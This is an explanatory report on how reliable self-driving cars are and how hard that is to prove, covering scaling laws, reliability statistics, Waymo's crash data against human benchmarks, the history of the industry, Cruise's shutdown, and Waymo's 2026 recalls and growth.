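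Prediction error fell smoothly toward a fixed minimum as Baniodeh and colleagues added computing. The error above that minimum followed a power law, so each doubling of computing cut it by the same proportion. With ten times the computing, the best model was about four times as large and trained on nearly three times as many examples. For the same computing, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed far more data. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving data shows cars going straight ahead, so a model needs a lot of it to see less common situations.

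Baniodeh and colleagues then tested whether models that predict better also drive better. They adapted the models to drive a simulated car along a route, in 30-second scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied. The number of failed scenarios also fell as training compute rose, again following a power law plus a constant. This was useful to learn because earlier studies comparing different kinds of model had found that better predictors were often not better drivers. Prediction and driving do seem to improve together when the design stays the same and only the scale changes.

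Failures on the road may not fall at the same rate. A scenario counted as failed if the simulated car caused a collision, or if it got significantly further or less far along its route than the human driver had. A model could therefore reduce the count a good deal by matching human pace, without avoiding any more crashes. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish that driving failures follow a power law.

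Even if they do, a power law means that each new nine needs a much larger training run than the last, although learning does fix many cases at once. If failures fall in inverse proportion to training computing, each further nine takes ten times as much computing. If they fall only with its square root, each takes a hundred times as much. A developer that doubled its training computing every year would again need a little over three years for each nine in the first case, and twice as long in the second.

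The constant could matter more than the slope. If more computing cannot remove a tenth of today's failures, scaling up the same model will never deliver another nine. Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether their constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic. They think the likelier causes are the limited size of their dataset, the overlap between training examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. A developer could improve all three, which would produce a new curve with a lower constant.

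Other studies have found a similar pattern. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a paper on training driving models to predict what their cameras will see, cites one study that found power-law gains from more data and another that found roughly log-linear gains, in which each tenfold increase in data adds about the same amount to the score. Baniodeh and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Zheng and colleagues, in which a model trained on 30,000 hours of driving improved markedly when the data included more rare scenarios. Developers can therefore get more from each hour of data by looking for unusual events. They can also train on the behavior of other road users. In Waymo's experiment, ten miles of observing them taught a model as much as two or three miles of its own vehicle's driving. All of those observations came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

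Prediction error is hard to rely on mainly because it is an average. If routine driving accounts for 99% of a model's total error, a new version that halves only the routine error will cut the average by almost half but crash just as often in emergencies.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem inside driving models. They trained some models to copy human driving from up to about 80,000 recorded nine-second scenes, and others by trial and error in a simulator. They then applied simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to read out its predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. More data helped the copying models most on easy cases, such as vehicles going straight, and much less on turns. Scale also helped the models disregard irrelevant distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still picked out the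 dangerous vehicle too late.

In another test, the models drove worse when Jeon and colleagues randomly removed other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. The models apparently relied on surrounding traffic in ways mostly unrelated to avoiding it. Correcting a model's mistaken prediction about another vehicle generally made the model's planned path safer. Better predictions can therefore prevent crashes, provided they come in the few moments when a crash is likely.

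In this study, the models that copied human driving stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes. Those that learned by trial and error had far fewer collisions after training on at most 10,000 scenes, and covered 99% of the distance to their goals. The simulator left out traffic lights and overpasses, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real streets. Still, learning by trial and error led to a lower failure rate than copying human driving did with more data, and a forecast that only extends one method's curve will miss such improvements.

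## How much testing does it take to show that a system is reliable enough?

After fixing a system's faults, a developer still has to show that the remaining failures are rare enough, and a short run without failures is weak evidence of that. A delivery robot that completes 100 rounds without failing might be nearly perfect, or it might fail on 3% of rounds and have been lucky. A robot with that failure rate would complete 100 rounds without failing about one time in 20.

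The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a system fails with probability p on each unit of use, and the failures are independent, its chance of getting through n units without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p, that is close to e^(−pn). Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate that would give such a clean record only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so:

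95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 1,000 test trips without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than about three trips in 1,000. After n trips without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so demonstrating each additional nine of reliability, such as 99.99% instead of 99.9%, takes ten times as many trips. One failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

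### How many miles does a self-driving car need?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, applies this to cars. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

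Many good cars would fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed when some failures occur.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
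| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Accepting a 50% chance reduces the required distance from 11 billion miles to 5 billion. If the car is only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years. The death rate for human drivers also changes during testing. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

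Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. But the billions of test miles in their report are for showing a small improvement over human drivers. A car that cut deaths by 80% would have about an 87% chance of causing no more than two deaths in 580 million miles, and that record would be enough to show that it was safer than the average driver.

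Testing time also depends on fleet size. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But a company that puts 10,000 driverless cars on the road has already released them, so the public bears the risk while the evidence is being gathered. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes, and regulations that change as results arrive.

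### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter target, usually less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for each critical system on an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. American drivers have about one death per 3 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, so the aviation target is roughly 330 times as strict.

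By the 3/n rule, showing that a system's failure rate is at most one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait 114 years on average to see a failure. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

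They also considered whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the failures they had already fixed. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the last of these appeared.

Redundant programs do not avoid the problem, because testers would have to show that the programs rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a century would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate about 300-fold.

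Littlewood and Strigini asked instead how much a test without failures should change someone's mind. In their model, a person who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000. To give it even odds of lasting a million hours after the same test, that person would have had to believe before the test that it would last close to a million hours. They considered other grounds for such a belief, including mathematical proofs, good development methods and the record of similar products, and found that all of these helped but fell far short even when combined.

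They did not conclude that such reliability is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. However, the evidence came from many switches over years of service, so nobody could have obtained it before the switches went into use.

Aviation deals with this through its software standard, DO-178, which sets requirements for how developers specify, review, test and document their code. The requirements get stricter as the harm a failure could do increases. The standard sets no maximum rate of software errors because its drafters found no estimation method that they trusted enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the current edition still gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, for the same reason.

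Engineers can also design a system so that less depends on any one program. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing proven designs in small steps and keeping safety-critical functions simple and separate from the rest. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise keeping interacting components few enough to analyze. British nuclear guidelines did not let a plant's designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate safety mechanism.

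These methods are harder to apply to a car that learned to drive from examples. Its neural networks are complex, and no specification lists everything it should do on a city street. Developers of self-driving cars therefore depend more on statistics than aircraft makers do, but their target is less strict and their fleets can accumulate experience quickly.

### Why old evidence loses value

A test record applies to one version of a system in one environment. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, so a developer cannot assume that a program is at least as reliable after a repair as before it. Strictly, the test count n must therefore restart from zero after each update.

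In practice, developers carry some confidence over from one release to the next, because most of the software is unchanged and earlier updates went well. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much confidence a run of successes justifies. If each release has the same unknown chance of meeting its target, and n releases in a row have met it, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, that is about 92%, much lower than anyone would want for a braking system.

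Combining the records of several versions can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet's older software has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 200 million miles, and a new version doubles that rate over its first 10 million. The combined rate rises only to 0.63. If the company examines the new version separately, it finds 12 crashes where it expected six. A count that high would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the crash rate hadn't changed. The company would learn almost nothing about the death rate from those 10 million miles, because even human drivers average only one death per 90 million miles.

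Moving to a new city also makes earlier test results less informative. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers had no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into a prediction for another. Driving in Phoenix can show that a car handles bright sun and wide roads, but it gives little evidence about whether the car can stop on ice.

### What can simulation and minor crashes add?

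A simulator can produce rare events on demand. If a child runs out from behind a parked car once in a million miles, 1,000 simulated cases include as many of these events as a billion miles of driving. This helps only if the simulated children and sensors behave like real ones, and if the simulator includes the situations that will cause trouble.

A bad result in simulation is therefore easier to trust than a good one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had only six of the 14 abilities tested. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, which is often enough to reject it without millions of miles of testing.

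Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the human mistakes that cause fatal crashes, but the test can't detect fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

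Minor crashes give results sooner because they are more common. Peter Bishop, who derived the limit on hidden faults with Bloomfield, replied to the RAND report in a post to a safety engineers' mailing list. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. A hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could then cover enough miles in a year.

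Waymo used this approach early on. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), 6.1 million miles with trained operators in the car were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions. When an operator took over, Waymo could simulate what would have happened otherwise, and it counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones.

Estimating deaths from minor crashes requires knowing what share of crashes are severe, and that share may be different for a machine than for human drivers. In Waymo's latest figures, about three of its 183 injury crashes, or 1.6%, caused serious injury or death. The share in its human benchmark is 5.7%, so applying the human share to Waymo's cars would have greatly overestimated their serious crashes. For another system, the human share could lead to an underestimate. A car might avoid nearly every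 minor collision but occasionally fail to detect a stopped truck while driving at full speed.

### How do Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'?

The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Their crash rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark for any of the 11 crash types.

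Waymo now publishes the same comparison for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the benchmark as exact.

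| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all types | 1,023 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
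| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Serious injury or death, all types | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an outside analysis titled *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

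IIHS first had to make the data comparable, because companies have to report far more minor incidents than ordinary drivers do. At one time, even scraping the underside of a car on a driveway counted as a crash. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, whereas human drivers would have had about 200. Their judgments could have been somewhat wrong without changing the overall result.

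Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reports that the driverless cars in the IIHS study rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Better software can reduce the crashes that other people cause, for instance by braking more gently, but it can't eliminate them.

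The two analyses differ most on Austin, where IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, but IIHS had relatively little data there. They also differ widely on San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures for Phoenix are closer, at 76% and 71%. The studies count different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog NYC suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain IIHS's low figure for San Francisco. In Waymo's data, the difference between the two cities comes almost entirely from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. The percentage reduction in a city therefore depends heavily on how well Waymo has estimated human crashes there.

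Nobody can do the same analysis for Waymo's competitors. IIHS says that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes because researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be 74%. The benchmark also reflects the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. This is reasonable because crash rates vary within a city, but the benchmark does not account for the time of day.

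Streetsblog NYC objects that a human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is too low a standard. Waymo replies that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. About three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver, and the share for injuries is probably lower. As a rough check, Waymo would still have 63% fewer injury crashes if the benchmark excluded three-tenths of its crashes and the adjustment for unreported ones.

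Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern driver assistance.

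There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they operate, but it does not extend to a new version of the software or a snowy city. The results exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, and none of the cities gets much snow. They also combine every version of the software since the service began, although about four-fifths of the miles date from after January 2025.

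### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and its figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A record of no deaths over that distance would only just meet the 95% standard, and after a single death, Waymo would need to drive more miles to meet it.

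The serious-injury figures are the best available substitute. Waymo had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it could not get the police report in time. The true number may therefore be higher, but even six would be a reduction of about 90%.

If Waymo's cars really cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that their death rate is below the national average. At its average pace since January 2025, Waymo would reach that distance around mid-2028, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing. A comparison with human drivers on the same city streets could require a different distance, because their death rate there differs from the national rate.

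## How did self-driving cars get from demonstrations to paid driverless service?

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By then, engineers had been demonstrating self-driving cars for more than thirty years.

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a five-tonne Mercedes van with cameras and computers. The van drove itself at up to 96 kilometres an hour along about 20 kilometres of German motorway that had not yet opened to traffic. In 1995 a car from the same group drove from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic, with the computer driving about 95% of the distance. That figure gives little idea of how often the car would have crashed without a person to take over.

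DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a series of races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant covered a little over seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. The 2007 race took place on the streets of a disused air base in California, where the cars had to obey traffic laws while sharing the road with other robots and human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, which was about 60 miles long and had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

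Google hired several of the leading engineers from these teams. Their first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the safety driver intervening, and they reached it in less than two years. Google also lent cars to employees for motorway commutes, but cameras showed that they stopped paying attention, and one fell asleep. The company gave up on a car that shared the driving and worked on one that needed no driver. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel. Two years later Waymo began testing near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

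| Year | Demonstration | Years until public driverless service in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Dickmanns's van on an empty motorway | 33 |
| 2007 | DARPA's race on a closed air base | 13 |
| 2010 | Google's ten 100-mile routes | 10 |
| 2015 | One passenger alone on public streets | 5 |
| 2017 | Waymo tests with an empty driver's seat | 3 |

The length of the delay depends on which demonstration we count from. Counting from 1987 gives thirty-three years, which overstates the last mile because the computers of that time could not have run anything like a modern driving system. Counting from the 2010 routes is fairer, because Google's cars could by then handle long stretches of real road, and the next ten years went largely into making them do it reliably.

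Waymo's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) give a rough idea of the pace of progress. Its test drivers took over for reportable reasons about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and about once every 30,000 miles in 2020. That is a 25-fold improvement in five years, or one more nine of reliability about every three and a half years. Companies decide for themselves which interventions to report, and Waymo tested on different roads in different years, so the true pace could have been quite different.

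### Were the delays technical, regulatory or financial?

Most of the delay before 2020 was technical. Arizona began inviting companies to test driverless cars in 2015 and set few conditions, but Waymo needed three years to go from its first tests without a driver to a public service. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, as KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) notes, but Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), didn't begin offering driverless rides in Austin until five years later.

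Regulators caused shorter delays, mainly in California, where a company needs one permit from the DMV to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. Waymo started driverless rides for its own employees in San Francisco in March 2022 and got permission to charge the public in August 2023. Some of those 17 months went into improving the cars, so the permits account for a year or so at most. How fast Waymo can expand in the state still depends on the commission, which in August 2026 let it expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

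Lack of money rarely slowed companies down, but it forced several to quit. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Argo AI closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. A developer working on the last mile has to pay engineers and run a fleet for years before fares bring in much, and few companies can do that without a very rich owner. Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that every company that had deployed uncrewed taxis in the United States by the end of 2025 had such an owner: GM owned Cruise, Amazon owns Zoox, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo.

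### What did the industry expect?

Executives expected this to go much faster. In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted complete autonomy in about two years. In June 2016 he said it was still a little less than two years away, and that regulators would need at least another year after that. In March 2018 he expected self-driving to cover essentially all kinds of driving by the end of 2019. Musk had assumed the technology would be ready before regulators allowed it, but in Arizona and Texas permission came first.

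Other executives also predicted self-driving cars too early. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that major executives had made by 2017, with the year each was supposed to come true. By January 2026, the dates for 18 of them had passed, some by seven years. By his count, none of those 18 had come true, even late.

Brooks judges the forecasts strictly and does not count a taxi service as driverless if remote staff help the cars. A more lenient judge might give some credit for what Waymo now does. The 18 misses are also weaker evidence than 18 independent mistakes would be, because the executives had seen similar demonstrations and were competing for the same investors and engineers, who preferred companies with early dates. Even so, if the forecasts had been honest estimates with errors in both directions, a few should have given dates that were too late, but by Brooks's count every forecast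 that had fallen due was too early.

In 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Another journalist, Timothy B. Lee, doubted that consumers would have them before the 2030s. According to National Review, they bet on whether the cars would be widely available to people without driving licences by her 16th birthday. The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that he won.

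Avent's prediction was closer than the executives' record might suggest. By that month, Waymo was giving half a million rides a week to people who needed no licence. But it served only a handful of metropolitan areas, and a 16-year-old girl could have opened an account in only one of them. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo first admitted teenagers in Phoenix in 2025 and added Nashville and six other cities only in the second half of 2026. Avent was right that such a service would exist by 2026, but he overestimated how far it would have spread.

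### The rise and fall of Cruise

For a time Cruise looked likely to beat Waymo. GM bought the San Francisco start-up in 2016. Waymo had begun in sunny suburbs with wide streets, but Cruise chose the dense streets of its home city, reasoning that a car that could cope there could cope almost anywhere. In June 2022 it became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, at first only at night, in part of the city and in good weather. Brooks credits it with the first regular service in the centre of a major American city. In August 2023 California let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

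Less than two months later, on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as it would after a minor collision, dragging her about 20 feet.

This was a long-tail failure. Engineers had programmed the car to pull over after a collision as a safety measure. That is the right response to nearly every collision, but it was disastrous in a case so unusual that Cruise had probably never tested for it.

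Cruise's staff did not make clear to regulators that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere. GM gave up on robotaxis and shut the service down in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

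All three kinds of delay contributed to the closure. A technical fault caused the injury, a regulator stopped the service because it no longer trusted the company, and the owner decided that rebuilding would cost too much. A driverless company can evidently lose its right to operate over one crash, even one that a human driver started, and an average crash rate does not measure that risk.

### How fast has Waymo grown?

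Waymo was the main survivor, and its service grew tenfold in less than two years. The figures below come from UA.News, OODA Loop's *Alphabet's Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week* (2024) and Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| October 2024 | more than 150,000 |
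| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | more than 500,000 |

Waymo's rides doubled in about three months during the summer of 2024. From October 2024 to March 2026, they doubled roughly every ten months. Waymo had given 20 million rides by February 2026, including 15 million in 2025.

The number of cities also rose quickly. Waymo served five at the start of 2026. It reached 14 in early September by adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and 15 by the end of October. In the last week of October, it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its fleet tripled in a year and a half, from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to the 4,488 that Waymo recalled in November 2026.

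Growth in rides has since slowed. In early December, UA.News was still quoting the figure of more than 500,000 rides a week from earlier in the year. The best recent data are for California, from Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo's weekly rides there rose to about 330,000 in April, fell to about 288,000 in July and August, and reached a record 357,000 in September. This was 50% more than the previous September, a rate at which rides double about every 20 months, but only 8% more than in April.

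Slower percentage growth is normal for a larger service, and Waymo expanded mostly in other states this year. But the summer dip came while Waymo had its cars off the freeways because of a technical problem.

### Freeways, floods and school buses

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and had to stop twice within a year. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes how some of its cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. The company paused freeway trips in May 2026, recalled 3,800 cars in June and resumed freeway trips at the end of July. A recall of a self-driving car usually means new software, which may not require taking the car to a workshop.

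The May pause ended, but the problem came back. Three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in every other state. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo produces enough evidence that its cars can drive there safely.

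On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars obeyed an officer's signal until something briefly blocked its view of him. Waymo had already updated the cars' software to address this second problem.

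School buses have been an equally persistent problem. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, with its red lights flashing and its folding stop sign extended. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The regulator noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that there had probably been other cases. At that mileage, a mistake that a car makes once in a million miles happens about twice a week.

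There had been other violations. Austin's school district documented 19, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street. Waymo recalled its cars in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in which a car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus could drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop arm.

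Waymo finished installing the new software in November 2025, before it filed the recall. But two more incidents occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and both are now part of a separate inquiry by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the known violations had come after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

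Waymo's cars could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, the company had no permanent fix at first, so by April 20, 2026 it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. In San Antonio, floodwater swept one of its cars off the road. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

These cases help show how hard each further nine is to gain. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on hidden faults assumes that engineers fix each fault the first time it appears. Waymo's engineers needed more than one attempt to fix the problems with school buses and construction zones, even though they had a great deal of data on both. One likely reason is that construction zones have thousands of different arrangements of cones, signs and lanes, so a fix for the ones on record may not work for a new one.

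An operator can also lower its failure rate per mile immediately, without improving its cars, by restricting where and when they drive. If they fail on freeways or in storms, it can keep them off freeways and indoors during storms. This is a sensible way to protect the public, and Level 4 is designed to permit it. But a service that has to make every trip a human driver would make cannot restrict its cars this way.

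### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo started with a few cars that carried laser sensors and detailed maps, and removed the driver in one small area at a time. Tesla has instead sold Full Self-Driving since 2016, a system that relies on cameras and works almost anywhere. Drivers have supervised it for billions of miles, and Tesla planned to improve it until it no longer needed supervision.

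Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in mid-2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk promised 500 cars in the city by the end of the year, and by November he was talking about doubling the fleet. He had also named six other cities for 2025, but Tesla launched in none of them that year. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service.

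Tesla has progressed well beyond that assessment in 2026. It had 42 autonomous vehicles on Texas's register in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to KEDT. It launched in San Antonio on November 9 and now carries passengers in several Texas cities and in Florida. Waymo added 771 vehicles in Texas over the same six months.

The registered cars may not all be in service, however. Tesla says on its website that the taxis have caused no injuries, but it does not publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate an injury rate. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

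It is therefore too early to say whether Tesla has disproved Waymo's argument that supervised driving leads to a "false summit". Tesla did get from supervised to driverless rides, about ten years after it began selling Full Self-Driving and eight years after Musk's first deadline. If its fleet keeps growing at this rate without a serious crash, Tesla's approach will have worked, with cars that should be cheaper to build than Waymo's.

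Zoox is much smaller. At the start of 2026 it was giving free rides to approved applicants in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in a vehicle with no driver controls. Brooks estimated at the time that it was about two years behind Waymo. Zoox has been expanding since, and so has Motional, another American developer.

In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Waymo averaged about 290,000 a week over that year. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. The Chinese companies have different regulators and cheaper cars than Waymo, but they also grew from a few test vehicles to large services in the early 2020s. The timing of the breakthrough therefore seems to depend more on the state of the technology than on anything particular to Waymo.

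### Fast growth within limits

Driverless taxis are still a tiny part of American driving. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, about as far as the country's human drivers travel in 45 minutes. Most of Waymo's cities are in the south and west. This winter will be its first with public riders in Denver, its most northerly city, so it has yet to show that it can run a dependable service through months of snow.

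In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, according to Hubbard. The average ride was 4.25 miles, and Waymo drove about 8.2 miles for each ride. Human taxi drivers also drive empty a lot of the time, but Waymo's share of empty miles had been falling earlier in the year. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers or been preparing to open new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left cars in the wrong places.

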